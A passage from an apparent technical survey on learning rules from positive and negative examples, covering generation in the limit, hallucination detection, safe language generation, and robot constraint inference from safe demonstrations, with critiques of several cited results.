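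Conversely, a learner may be able to make few mistakes in a run of known length but be unable to generate in the limit. Suppose the actions come in blocks of size 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each block may contain one forbidden action. A learner that knows how long it will run can pick a large enough block and use a different action from it each time, so it makes at most one mistake. A learner that must run forever uses up every block it enters and may make a mistake in each new one. Li and colleagues prove that no learner can generate in the limit from this class, although the share of outputs that are mistakes can shrink to zero.

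So an agent can act acceptably without knowing what is forbidden, but generation in the limit puts no bound on how many examples it needs before it does so consistently. When the closure dimension is finite, the agent needs at most one more distinct example than that dimension. If the engineers can calculate it, they can keep the agent from acting on its own until it has seen that many.

In other classes, a cautious agent can limit itself to actions in the closure. When the closure contains only the demonstrated actions, as in the one-forbidden-action class, the agent has to repeat one of them or ask for help.

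## Detecting and avoiding bad outputs with and without negative examples

A learner that generates in the limit eventually stops making mistakes, but nobody can tell when. Engineers might therefore want a separate program that checks whether the learner can still produce invalid outputs. With language models, the usual worry is hallucination, which means producing fluent but false statements.

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Amin Karbasi and colleagues treat hallucination detection as another version of Gold's game. The rule is the set of true statements. The detector has a list of candidate rules, sees a text of true statements, and can check whether the model under test can output a given statement. After each example, it judges whether any of the model's possible outputs is false. It succeeds if its judgments are correct from some step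 onwards. Karbasi and colleagues prove that a countable class of rules has a successful detector exactly when the class is identifiable from a text.

### Why detection is as hard as identification

One can build a detector from any learner that identifies the rule. After t examples, the detector takes the learner's current guess and checks the first t statements on a list of all possible statements. It raises an alarm if the model can output any of these statements that the guess excludes. Once the guess has settled on the true rule, there are no more false alarms, and if the model can output a false statement, the detector eventually reaches it.

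To build a learner from a detector, Karbasi and colleagues run the detector on the candidate rules, treating each as if it were a model. After t examples, the learner looks at the first t rules and guesses the earliest one that fits the examples and that the detector clears. As in the proof of Angluin's theorem, the examples eventually rule out every rule listed before the true one that excludes a true statement. Positive examples can't rule out an earlier rule that strictly contains the true one, but such a rule includes a false statement, so the detector eventually raises an alarm. The learner therefore settles on the true rule.

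The one-forbidden-action class shows the difficulty. Suppose the agent under test will use every action, so it is faultless only if everything is permitted. The adversary that keeps a learner from identifying this class can fool the detector in the same way. It withholds one action from the examples until the detector raises an alarm, then shows that action and withholds another. Either the detector misses a forbidden action, or every action eventually appears and the detector has raised infinitely many false alarms about a faultless agent.

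Karbasi and colleagues illustrate their theorem with the class containing the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, and mistakenly state that it has no detector. Every rule in the class has a tell-tale set, so the class is identifiable and, by their theorem, has a detector. If the true rule is the even numbers, a learner will eventually identify it, and the detector will then accept a model that outputs multiples of 4 and flag one that outputs multiples of 3.

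### Detection with labels

If the detector receives an informant instead of a text, detection is possible for every countable class. The detector raises an alarm as soon as it sees a statement that is labeled false and that the model can output. A model with no false outputs never triggers the alarm, while any other model eventually does, because an informant eventually labels every statement.

This detector keeps a list of known errors and does not use the true statements or the list of candidates to guess a rule. Its alarms are therefore always correct, but it can miss errors that have not yet been labelled. For example, if an agent can use a command that wipes the disk and that command is the 9,000th item to receive a label, the detector may report no error 8,999 times before it raises an alarm.

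### Producing everything valid and nothing else

Labels also help a generator that has to produce everything the rule allows. Given only positive examples, a broad family of generators can't eventually produce all the unseen valid items and nothing else unless the class is identifiable. Kalavasis and colleagues report that later work, some of it their own, extended this result to all generators, for every class that violates a variant of Angluin's condition.

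Allowing a generator to omit finitely many valid items doesn't remove the barrier if its range of possible outputs must eventually stop changing. In the one-forbidden-action class, a generator's range after t examples could be every action numbered above t. That range omits only finitely many permitted actions and eventually excludes the forbidden one, but it never stops changing.

With labels, the barrier disappears for every countable class. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that correctly labelled examples arrive independently at random and that every item, permitted or forbidden, has a positive probability of appearing. They prove that each countable class then has a learner whose chance of guessing the wrong rule after n examples is at most

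C · e^(−cn),

where C and c are positive constants that depend on the true rule and the distribution. Apart from trivial classes, no learner can achieve a faster rate. A generator can then use the guessed rule to produce all its unseen items, and its chance of error also falls exponentially.

The proof divides the examples into batches, runs a learner like Gold's on each batch, and takes a majority vote. If the batches are large enough for most of the learners to be right, the chance of a wrong vote shrinks exponentially with the number of batches. Labels let the learner estimate how large the batches need to be. With positive examples alone, the learner has to keep increasing the batch size without knowing when it is large enough, so even for identifiable classes the method's error shrinks slightly slower than exponentially.

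An exponential rate can still be slow in practice because c may be tiny. In the one-forbidden-action class, if the forbidden action makes up one labelled example in a million, the learner needs about 4.6 million examples to bring the chance of missing it below 1%.

### Negative examples that leave gaps

An automatic checker can supply unlimited negative examples without labelling the important cases. *Flood and Harvest* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that generate mathematics using a proof checker. The checker recognizes valid statements, but the system is supposed to find valuable ones, and it can learn what is valuable only from examples in the literature.

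The checker makes it easier to produce exactly the unseen valuable statements only by revealing which statements are valid. When candidate rules share the same valid statements, everything the checker rejects lies outside all of them, so a rejection can't rule any of them out. Similarly, a command interpreter that rejects misspelled commands provides endless negative examples, but none of them helps an agent find out which correctly spelled command wipes the disk.

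With the checker, a system can output every unseen valid statement. This covers everything valuable without asserting anything false, but it also produces many trivial statements. *Flood and Harvest* calculates to what extent trivial output is unavoidable for one especially hard family of classes. Suppose the literature contains 60% of the valuable statements. A generator that outputs only finitely many trivial statements can guarantee covering at most 30% of the valuable ones. If it may output infinitely many trivial statements, even if their share of its output shrinks to zero, it can guarantee 70%. A mathematician can ignore a trivial theorem, but if a robot tries every permitted action, each extra one may do damage.

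### Learning from harmful examples

In *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026) give the learner examples from two unknown sets, K and H. K contains the valid strings, such as sensible answers to a question, and H contains the harmful ones. Every string in K eventually appears with the label "valid", and every string in H with the label "harmful". A string in both sets may appear as valid long before it appears as harmful.

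The safe strings are those in K but not in H. If there are infinitely many, the learner must eventually output only unseen safe strings. If there are finitely many or none, it must eventually refuse to output anything.

Before turning to generation, Anastasopoulos and colleagues ask whether a learner can identify the safe set. Harmful strings are negative examples of that set, so one might expect this to be as easy as learning from an informant. They show that it can be impossible, using a class in which the strings are whole numbers:

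1. The adversary shows every integer as valid and 0, 2, 4, … as harmful, until the learner guesses that no negative number is harmful.
2. The adversary shows −1 as harmful, and waits for the learner to guess that −1 is the only harmful negative number.
3. The adversary shows −2 as harmful, waits for the corresponding guess, and continues in this way.

If the learner leaves out any of these guesses, the adversary shows no more harmful negative numbers, and the learner fails to identify that safe set. If it makes them all, every negative number is harmful, so only the positive odd numbers are safe and the learner has been wrong infinitely often.

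The learner fails here because a valid number may later prove harmful, so the label "valid" never confirms that a number is safe. Only the harmful labels carry information, and they amount to a text for H. The candidates for H are an infinite sequence of ever larger sets together with their union, and by Gold's theorem a class with this structure can't be identified from text. Anastasopoulos and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to missing negative examples, since some strings may be neither valid nor harmful and so never appear. That can't be the reason here, because every integer is valid, so everything outside the safe set is harmful and eventually gets that label.

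A learner can also fail for lack of negative examples without any such reversals. Suppose an agent's valid commands are a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, with at most one exception, while the harmful commands are on a separate, known list. The exception is neither valid nor harmful, so it never appears as an example. The harmful examples then add no information, and the learner faces the ordinary one-forbidden-action problem again. If instead all the commands are valid and at most one of them is also harmful, the problem is as easy as with an informant.

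### From safe generation to identification

Anastasopoulos and colleagues also argue that generating safe strings is at least as hard as identifying a rule. Their argument uses a safe generator to test whether one rule lies inside another, with the first as K and the second as H. If it does, no string is safe and the generator must refuse. Otherwise, the generator should produce a string that belongs only to the first rule. A learner can use these comparisons to put narrower rules before broader ones, then guess the first that fits its examples.

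The proof has a gap. The generator may need a different amount of time to get each comparison right, and the learner keeps adding new rules, so there may never be a time when all the comparisons are right. The one-forbidden-action class shows that the conclusion can fail. For any two rules K and H in this class, at most one action is in K but not in H. A generator that always refuses is therefore correct, but no learner can identify the class.

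The argument can be repaired for classes in which every rule that strictly contains another has infinitely many extra items. The learner gives the generator its own examples as the harmful ones, and tries each candidate rule as K. It guesses the first candidate that fits the examples and for which the generator refuses. If the candidate is the true rule, no string is safe, so the generator eventually refuses. If the candidate is strictly broader, the generator eventually produces a string. The learner needs correct answers only for the true rule and the finitely many candidates before it.

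Safe generation is therefore impossible for some classes. Suppose commands come in infinitely many families, each with infinitely many members, and each rule forbids at most one family. No learner can identify this class from a text, for the same reason as with single actions. Safe generation is also impossible if K and H can each be any rule in the class.

### When safe generation is possible

Safe generation is always possible if every candidate for K has infinitely many strings outside every candidate for H, even when neither K nor H is identifiable. Anastasopoulos and colleagues combine a guess at K with a guess at H. The guess at K comes from Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm and eventually lies inside K. The guess at H can be the first candidate that fits all the harmful examples, which eventually contains the true harmful set. Any string in the guess at K but not in the guess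 at H is then safe, and by assumption there are infinitely many such strings.

Without that assumption, these cautious guesses may leave the learner nothing to output even though infinitely many strings are safe. Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that an overly broad definition of harm can make the task intractable. The difficulty arises when the learner can't rule out that everything valid is harmful. Breadth alone doesn't cause this, since a policy that forbids a chatbot to discuss anything except the weather is very broad but still leaves an endless supply of safe sentences.

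The task is also possible if only finitely many valid strings are harmful. An ordinary generator then needs no labels showing which strings are harmful. Each harmful valid string eventually appears as an example, and the generator never repeats examples, so it eventually stops producing harmful strings. This offers little protection in practice, because a dangerous recipe can be paraphrased endlessly, and each paraphrase counts as a new string.

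Anastasopoulos and colleagues argue that safe generation can be impossible even when K and H are both identifiable, because no program can always decide whether one infinite set lies inside another. However, a learner that only has to be right eventually can refuse until it finds a string in K but not in H. If the set of these safe strings is always either infinite or empty, finding one means there are infinitely many, so identifiability is enough. The problem is harder if the set can be finite but not empty, because the learner may not be able to tell whether there are more safe strings than it has found.

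### What "impossible" means for a particular model

These impossibility results show that for some classes of rules, every learner fails on at least one rule and one sequence of examples. They don't show how often a learner fails, or that people will fail to find a particular model's errors.

If a model has finitely many possible outputs, a detector can succeed from true statements alone, whatever the class. It checks more and more of the possible outputs and raises an alarm whenever one hasn't yet appeared among the examples. If all the outputs are true, they eventually all appear and the alarms stop. Real models with a length limit have finitely many outputs, but a model that writes up to 100 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ of them. The alarms would stop only after every one had appeared in the examples, so this result is as remote from practice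 as the impossibility theorem.

The theorems also depend on how the examples arrive. Karbasi and colleagues, like Anastasopoulos and colleagues, assume the worst possible order. Karbasi and colleagues add that their results also hold for random examples, but this is true only if the learner knows little about the distribution. If the learner can compute a lower bound on how often each true statement appears, it can use Kapur and Bilardi's method to identify the rule, which a detector can then use.

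These learners have unlimited time and get no feedback on whether their outputs are right. The impossibility results therefore also hold for learners with less time. The positive results guarantee only that a detector will succeed eventually, so it may still judge a dangerous model safe for years.

The labels and examples must also be correct. *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback* (Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang, 2026) constructs a class from which a learner can generate if all its examples are valid, but not if even one may be invalid. Leaving out one valid example can also make generation impossible.

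### Human feedback in training

Many developers train language models on human judgments of the models' outputs, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Karbasi and colleagues present their theorems as support for this method and call negative examples "fundamentally necessary" for detecting hallucinations. Kalavasis and colleagues draw a similar but more cautious conclusion about generating a broad range of outputs without errors.

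The word "necessary" is too strong. The theorems show that true statements alone are not always enough and that complete labels are enough. They don't rule out that other kinds of evidence, such as known frequencies, could also be enough. Karbasi and colleagues describe SelfCheckGPT, a method that asks a model the same thing several times and treats inconsistent answers as a sign of hallucination. It needs no labelled falsehoods, but it isn't guaranteed to work.

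Human feedback also gives a learner far less than an informant does, because people can label only finitely many outputs. Bai and colleagues show the effect of this limit in a model introduced by Charikar and Pabbaraju, where a learner sees a text and may also ask whether items of its choice are permitted. A learner that asks one question after each example can identify every countable class, because it can ask about every item in turn and so create its own informant.

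By contrast, a fixed number of questions doesn't enlarge the range of classes from which a learner can generate in the limit. A learner without access to answers can imitate one that asks by answering each question "no" unless the item has already appeared among the examples, and restarting the imitation after every new example. If a "no" was wrong, the item eventually appears and the answer becomes "yes". Because the number of questions is limited, this can happen only finitely many times, after which all the answers are correct.

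The same argument applies to identification and to detecting false outputs. Even a million questions would not guarantee that a learner identifies the one-forbidden-action class. This partly answers Karbasi and colleagues' open question of how many negative examples a detector needs. If true statements alone are not enough for a class, no fixed number of answers will be enough either.

A limited number of answers can still save a great deal of time. The imitation works only because every permitted item eventually appears, which may take too long to be practical. The warehouse vehicle's learner can find all four limits with a few dozen questions, while a learner that relies on demonstrations may wait years to see the fastest run or the heaviest load.

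Feedback on a model's own outputs is closer to the counterexamples in Jain and Kinber's work than to a random set of labels, because it can target the mistakes the model makes. But Jain and Kinber's learner always receives a counterexample when its guess is too broad, while human raters may leave a model's errors uncorrected. Raters often choose the better of two answers, both of which may be false, and they may not notice a convincing error.

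The case for human feedback therefore rests mainly on experiments. Karbasi and colleagues cite one in which a classifier was trained on a model's internal states for sentences labelled true or false. It detected falsehoods significantly better than methods based on the model's probabilities. They also cite work in which a little human feedback made language models much better at detecting hallucinations.

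## Inferring constraints from safe demonstrations

Robots often have to learn from unlabelled recordings that contain no forbidden behaviour, with nobody to question. To infer what is forbidden, roboticists usually assume that the demonstrator minimizes a known quantity, such as distance or time, while obeying an unknown constraint. Any way of doing the same task that achieves a lower value must then break the constraint, because otherwise the demonstrator would have chosen it. Each such alternative serves as a negative example that nobody has to carry out.

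This premise makes both running examples much easier. After a safe run at 2 metres per second, the warehouse vehicle's speed limit could be 2.1 or 5. But if the driver wants to arrive as early as possible and keeps the vehicle at 2 on a clear, straight aisle, the limit must be 2. In the one-forbidden-action class, suppose a₇ would finish a job in one step and the staff use three other commands instead. If they always take the fewest steps they can, a₇ must be forbidden, so one safe demonstration identifies the rule.

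### A detour on a grid

Suppose a robot moves between neighbouring cells of a warehouse floor, never diagonally, and the demonstrator makes as few moves as possible. The learner observes two runs but isn't told that cells B4 and C1 are forbidden.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | run 1 | run 1 | run 1 | run 1 | run 1 |
| B | both runs | run 2 | run 2 | forbidden | run 1 |
| C | forbidden | not visited | run 2 | not visited | not visited |

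Run 1 goes from B1 to B5 through row A, which takes six moves. Going straight along row B would have taken four, so at least one of B2, B3 and B4 must be forbidden. Run 2 goes from B1 to C3 through B2 and B3, so both of those are permitted and B4 is the forbidden cell.

The learner will never discover that C1 is forbidden, however many perfect demonstrations it sees. A route through C1 has to connect B1 and C2, and going through B2 instead takes just as many moves. Banning C1 never forces the demonstrator to take a longer route, so the learner never sees a detour from which it could infer the ban.

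### Sampling cheaper routes

A real robot usually has too many possible routes to list. The method that Chou and colleagues published in 2018 samples them instead:

1. It starts from a trajectory that is cheaper than the demonstration and obeys all the known constraints, such as the robot's physical limits and the start and goal of the task. It changes this trajectory in a random direction by a random amount, keeps the result if it is still cheap enough and obeys the known constraints, and repeats. In the long run, this "hit-and-run" sampling covers all the cheaper trajectories evenly.
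2. It labels every sampled trajectory unsafe.
3. It divides the space into cells and gives each cell a variable that is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is permitted. The variables must add up to 0 along each demonstration and to at least 1 along each unsafe trajectory. An integer program, which is an optimization problem with whole-number variables, finds values that satisfy all these conditions.

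Several forbidden sets usually fit the demonstrations. To check whether a cell must be forbidden, the method sets that cell's variable to 0 and tries to solve the program again. If no solution exists, every set that fits forbids the cell. On the warehouse floor, run 1 requires B2 + B3 + B4 ≥ 1 and run 2 sets B2 and B3 to 0, so B4 can't be 0.

A long unsafe trajectory doesn't show which of its cells is forbidden, so Chou and colleagues also change only short stretches of a demonstration. If the new trajectory differs at a single point and scores better on the task's objective, that point must be forbidden, and the trajectory is in effect a near miss that the method has constructed itself.

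Researchers still use this scheme. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025), a system that turns language instructions into robot control, looks for a constraint that holds at every step of the safe demonstrations and fails at at least one step of each simulated unsafe trajectory.

### Which part of a constraint is learnable

Chou and colleagues showed that a learner with this kind of evidence can prove only the outer layer of a forbidden region to be forbidden. If the robot moves at most a distance Δx in one time step, every state that the learner can prove forbidden lies within Δx of the region's edge. To prove that one state on a trajectory better than the demonstrated one is forbidden, the learner has to know that all the others are permitted, so the robot must be able to reach the forbidden state from a permitted one in a single step. If the learner uses continuous trajectories directly, it can prove only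 that the edge itself is forbidden.

Missing the interior does little harm, since a robot that starts outside the region has to enter through the outer layer. Gaps in that layer are more dangerous, and the theorem doesn't rule them out, because it only limits where the provably forbidden states can lie and doesn't guarantee that the learner will find them all. When cost is path length, for example, the learner can't prove much about the long straight sides of an obstacle, because no shortcut passes through just one point there. Similarly, three possible forbidden sets remained after four demonstrations in the five-by-five grid test, because no task had a lower-cost route through only one of the two uncertain cells.

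A learner can infer more if it knows what kind of shape the forbidden region has. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) describes regions by a few parameters, such as the sides of a box. Its method can then classify unvisited places as certainly safe, certainly unsafe or uncertain.

Suppose the learner on the warehouse floor assumes that the forbidden cells form one rectangle. The rectangle must include B4 and avoid every cell in the two runs, so it is either B4 alone or B4 and C4. The learner concludes that B4 is certainly forbidden, C4 is uncertain, and C1, C2 and C5 are certainly safe. But C1 is forbidden, because the true region has two separate parts. The guarantee fails when the learner allows too few parts, and Chou and colleagues point out that data alone can't give a reliable upper limit on their number. Some part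 of the region may never have affected a demonstration.

### Demonstrators who usually choose well

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) replaces the perfect optimizer with a demonstrator who tends to choose better routes. The probability that the demonstrator chooses a permitted route with reward R is proportional to e^(βR). When β is 0, the demonstrator chooses among permitted routes at random, and as β grows, the choices approach those of a perfect optimizer.

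This lets the learner apply the size principle to routes and measure how strongly the demonstrations support a prohibition. Suppose an unconstrained demonstrator would take a route from some group with probability p. Forbidding the whole group makes every other route 1/(1 − p) times as probable, so N demonstrations that avoid the group become 1/(1 − p)ᴺ times as probable. If half of all runs would normally cross a cell and ten runs avoid it, a ban makes the data 1,024 times as probable. If only 1% of runs would cross the cell, the factor is about 1.1.

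The method can even find the ban on C1. The routes from B1 to C2 through C1 and through B2 are equally short. If the chance of a longer route is negligible and the demonstrator has no other reason to choose between these two, ten runs through B2 are 1,024 times as likely with a ban on C1 as without one. However, the demonstrator may be in the habit of going through B2.

As in the number game, likelihood alone favours the strictest rule, which here forbids everything not seen in the demonstrations. Greedy versions of the method start with no constraints and repeatedly add the one that raises the likelihood most, so someone has to decide when the increase is too small to justify adding another.

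McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extend the method to systems with uncertain outcomes, where even a careful demonstrator accepts some risk. Their algorithm estimates both the constraints and how much risk the demonstrator accepts. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from the same likelihood objective. Later methods use neural networks to represent constraints on continuous quantities.

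*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) describes one neural method, by Konwoo Kim and others, as a game between two players who take turns. One player trains a policy to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraint. The other looks for a constraint that penalizes the policy's behaviour as much as possible compared with the expert's. The policy's shortcuts act as the negative examples. Because the policy may try forbidden shortcuts during training, it is best trained in a simulator.

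### Learning without knowing the goal

In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues showed how to learn constraints when the demonstrators' rewards are unknown. They describe each behavior by its average features, such as how much noise and water a cleaning routine uses per hour. They assume that each constraint caps a weighted sum of these averages, so any mixture of two safe routines is also safe. If one routine averages 10 units of noise and 2 of water, and another averages 2 and 10, splitting time equally between them averages 6 of each, which is within every cap that both routines satisfy.

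The learner permits the convex hull of the demonstrations, which is the set of all their mixtures. This is the closure for constraints of this form. The learner needs no negative examples because it assumes the shape of the safe set, and the demonstrators' reasons for acting as they did don't matter. But it forbids everything outside the hull, which makes it excessively cautious.

Not every constraint has this form. A robot can pass a pillar on the left or the right, but its average position over the two routes may be inside the pillar. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* reports that Lindner and colleagues handle such cases by treating each state as a separate feature, which is practical only if there are few states. Using separate features also prevents the learner from generalizing to new places. A state that no demonstrator visited has an average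 of zero in every mixture, so the learner forbids it.

One-class models learn what the demonstrations look like and treat anything different as forbidden. They assume that the demonstrations cover safe behaviour well enough for unfamiliar behaviour to indicate danger. The decision-tree method is a one-class model that fits boxes around expert behaviour. The paper claims that the union of these boxes is convex, as in Lindner's approach, but this is false. In its own navigation example, two boxes form an L, and a straight line between two safe points can pass outside it.

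In the same work, the method used recordings of cars on German motorways to produce a rule against driving slower than 20.67 metres per second, or about 74 kilometres per hour. Perhaps no driver in the recordings had a reason to go slower, but a car in a traffic jam has to. Deeper trees fit the demonstrations more closely and so forbid more. According to the work, this may rule out valid behaviour that just happens to be missing from them.

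### Failure and inevitable failure

Even with perfect demonstrations, the learner may be unable to tell what the demonstrator was avoiding. Suppose the vehicle must not hit a shelf and can slow down by at most 2 metres per second every second. At 4 metres per second it needs 4 metres to stop, so a safe driver never travels at that speed when the shelf is less than 4 metres ahead. The rules "don't hit the shelf" and "never be too close to stop" therefore produce the same driving.

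Qadri and colleagues prove this in general. The failure set contains the states where the robot has already failed, and the backward reachable tube adds the states from which failure has become inevitable. An expert who avoids the failure set must also avoid the tube. The optimal behaviour is therefore the same under both constraints, and a learner can't use safe demonstrations to tell them apart.

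They also prove that an idealized version of constraint learning recovers the tube exactly, assuming the expert's behaviour is varied enough to visit every state outside it. Like a text in Gold's model, such demonstrations eventually include everything permitted, so a state that never appears must be inside the tube. Qadri and colleagues concede that a single task is unlikely to provide this coverage and suggest combining many tasks.

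They tested the result with a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. One version could steer and change speed quickly, and the other was less agile. For each version, they used about 200 safe demonstrations to train a neural network to recognize forbidden states. For the agile car, the learned region was close to the obstacle itself. For the less agile car, it was larger and resembled the tube that a numerical solver had calculated.

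This matters little if the robot that learns the constraint is the same kind as the one in the demonstrations. But a vehicle with brakes twice as strong would need only 2 metres to stop, so the learned constraint would keep it farther away than necessary. Qadri and colleagues propose learning constraints from several kinds of vehicle and forbidding only the states that all of those constraints forbid, but they leave this for future work.

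### Learning from imagined violations

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues presented a method that works without recorded violations or a known model of how the robot moves. It uses the safe runs to learn to predict the robot's movements. It then changes the demonstrator's actions at random for 24 steps and predicts what would have happened. If the altered run would have earned more reward than the demonstration, counting the reward expected after those steps, the method treats it as unsafe.

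Zhang and colleagues prove that every such run breaks the constraint at some step if the demonstrator behaves optimally and all the predictions are exact. Neither condition holds perfectly in practice, but on five simulated robots, between 92% and 100% of the runs selected this way violated the constraint.

The method also uses evidence from the demonstrations themselves. If a driver would get more reward for going faster but stays at 2 metres per second, a constraint must be limiting the speed. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions express this mathematically, and under mild assumptions they hold at the best permitted solution of a smooth problem. If a small change to that solution would increase the reward, an active constraint must rule the change out. When engineers already know the constraint's form, this can be enough to find its limits. Using one demonstration per robot, Zhang and colleagues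 estimated the edge of a forbidden zone for one robot at −2.98, when the true position was −3.

They tested the full method in four simulated mazes, with about 30,000 safe steps as training data for each. They compared it with ICSDICE, an earlier method, which also received 7,000 steps that might include violations. A planner using the new method's maps spent 4% to 9% of its time in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. Imperfect steering caused some of these violations, since even with the true map the planner spent up to 6% of its time in forbidden areas.

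The five simulated robots, which walk, run or hop, were harder. Each had about 50 safe runs to learn from. In tests of 1,000 steps, robots trained with the new method committed 35% to 97% fewer violations than those trained with ICSDICE. A walking robot with a speed limit averaged 74 violations instead of 170, and a four-legged one averaged 3 instead of 88. The constraint was learned from safe data alone, but to train the robots' final policies, Zhang and colleagues also used 200,000 steps of mixed behaviour, after removing whatever the learned constraint classified as unsafe.

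These results don't show that recorded violations are useless, because ICSDICE differs from the new method in many other ways and had no labels showing which of the extra steps were violations.

### The same method with and without unsafe examples

Zhang and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison by switching parts of their own method on and off. They gave each version pairs of states, one permitted and one forbidden, and measured how often it rated the forbidden one as more dangerous, which random guessing would do half the time.

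A version that knew only that the demonstrations were safe was right 51% of the time on average. Assuming that the demonstrator behaved optimally raised this to 56%, and adding the imagined unsafe runs raised it to 75%. Without those runs, the optimality assumption gave 98% accuracy on a running robot with a position limit, but did no better than chance on most of the other tasks.

The versions also differed in how much they permitted. The table gives the share of steps each one allowed in a set of mixed behaviour.

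| Robot and hidden limit | Truly permitted | Safe runs and optimality only | Imagined unsafe runs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| four-legged, forward speed | 77% | 99% | 68% |
| four-legged, joint speed | 63% | 89% | 53% |
| hopping, foot angle | 45% | 59% | 24% |
| running, position | 51% | 39% | 36% |
| walking, forward speed | 26% | 69% | 20% |

Without unsafe runs, the learned rule was too permissive for four of the five robots. For the walking robot, it allowed 69% of all steps when only 26% were safe, so it must have allowed at least 58% of the unsafe steps. With the imagined runs, the rule was too strict for every robot. For the hopping robot, it forbade at least 47% of the safe steps.

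A version trained only on the imagined unsafe runs forbade everything. Three of the five robots then committed almost no violations, but mainly because they accomplished almost nothing. The method needed the safe runs to set the boundary between allowed and forbidden states, as well as the unsafe runs to determine which states were more dangerous.

The unsafe examples in this comparison were predicted by assuming that any run with a higher reward than the demonstrations must be forbidden. Recorded accidents would not require this assumption.

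*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* describes a method that learns from safe demonstrations and sets upper bounds on how valuable a state can be. On a navigation task, the full method's safety cost averaged 34.2, with a standard deviation of 2.7. Without the explicit bounds, the average fell to 29.0 but the standard deviation rose to 14.0, so the bounds made the robot's safety more predictable but did not improve it on average.

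### Careless demonstrators

If demonstrators sometimes take a longer route than necessary, a detour no longer proves that a shortcut is forbidden. Chou and colleagues allow for this by assuming that a demonstration's cost is at most 1 + δ times that of the best permitted route. The demonstration then proves only that routes with a cost below its own cost divided by 1 + δ are unsafe. On the warehouse floor, the detour took six moves. If the demonstrator may take up to 50% more moves than necessary, the detour proves only that routes of fewer than 6/1.5 = 4 moves are unsafe. The straight route takes exactly four, so the detour doesn't prove that it is unsafe.

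A learner can instead assign each route a probability of being unsafe. Chou and colleagues did this with human steering commands collected in a driving simulator. They treated any route with a cost below 90% of the driver's as certainly unsafe, and lowered the probability from one to zero as the cost rose from 90% to 100%. The resulting map had the largest error of all their experiments.

Less optimal demonstrations can also lead a learner to forbid safe behavior. When Zhang and colleagues estimated a position limit for the four-legged robot from one demonstration, they got −2.05 instead of −3, so the learned rule forbade the safe positions between those two values. They note that this demonstration fitted the optimality conditions less well than the others.

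Missing data can have the same effect. In one of Chou and colleagues' experiments, the method marked a cluster of safe cells as certainly forbidden. It checks a more efficient route only at certain moments, so it may skip the cell where the route breaks the rule. If all but one of the cells it checks are known to be safe, it wrongly concludes that the remaining one is forbidden.

A demonstrator who breaks the rule causes the opposite error, as one reckless run did with the smallest box. Scobee and Sastry's method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it.

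### Preferences that look like prohibitions

The premise also fails if the engineers are wrong about what the demonstrator wants. Suppose B4 is permitted but has a bumpy floor, and the driver goes around it to protect the goods. A learner that considers only the number of moves will conclude that B4 is forbidden. A similar mistake may have occurred with the motorway recordings. The decision-tree method learned a rule that makes a car move left when there is enough room, and the paper says it is "debatable" whether this is desirable.

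A wrong cost function can also hide a real prohibition. If the engineers wrongly believe that drivers dislike high speeds, they will expect slow driving anyway and won't infer a speed limit from it.

Chou and colleagues point out in their 2019 work that learning costs and prohibitions together, by treating a prohibition as a very large cost, makes it unclear whether the demonstrator was avoiding a penalty or pursuing the ordinary goal. Qadri and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Adriana Hugessen and others that learning some kinds of constraint from a single task reduces to learning a reward.

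Several tasks can help to separate a dislike of the bumps from a ban on B4. Someone who merely dislikes the bumps may make two extra moves to avoid B4 but probably not twenty, whereas someone obeying a ban will make as many as necessary. Each detour sets a lower limit on how many extra moves the demonstrator is willing to make, but no finite number of detours proves that there is no upper limit.

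Engineers can also measure people's preferences where no constraint applies. Scobee and Sastry recorded people walking across an empty space and learned a reward function from their paths. They then put an obstacle in the space and inferred its location from new recordings. This works if people's preferences stay the same and the engineers know the original space had no hidden constraints.

Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when the learner has to estimate the reward. They trained a neural network to predict it and used the predictions in place of the true values. Average violations rose for all five robots, for example from 54 to 134 per 1,000 steps for the running robot and from 15 to 89 for the four-legged robot with a limit on joint speed.

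The method relies on how the predicted reward changes when the robot acts slightly differently, and a network can get those changes wrong even if it predicts rewards accurately. When Zhang and colleagues also trained the network to match the slopes of the true reward, violations fell to 51 and 67. However, engineers can't train a network this way if they don't know the true reward, because they won't know its slopes.

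### New tasks and new robots

A constraint learned from one task is most useful if it also holds for others, but demonstrations of a task reveal only the prohibitions that affect how it is done. A year of deliveries between B1 and C3 would never show that B4 is forbidden, because the shortest routes between those cells don't go near it. If the robot is then sent from B1 to B5, it will take the forbidden shortcut through B4. Recordings of more varied tasks would help more than additional recordings of the same task.

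Constraints also transfer imperfectly between robots. In the decision-tree experiments, a simulated car that had to reach a goal earned an average reward of 15.1 under constraints learned from its own expert demonstrations, but only 4.9 under constraints learned from a simpler robot doing the same task, with about as many violations. Under constraints learned from the car, the simpler robot's reward fell only slightly, from 13.9 to 12.2, but its safety cost rose from 27.9 to 41.0.
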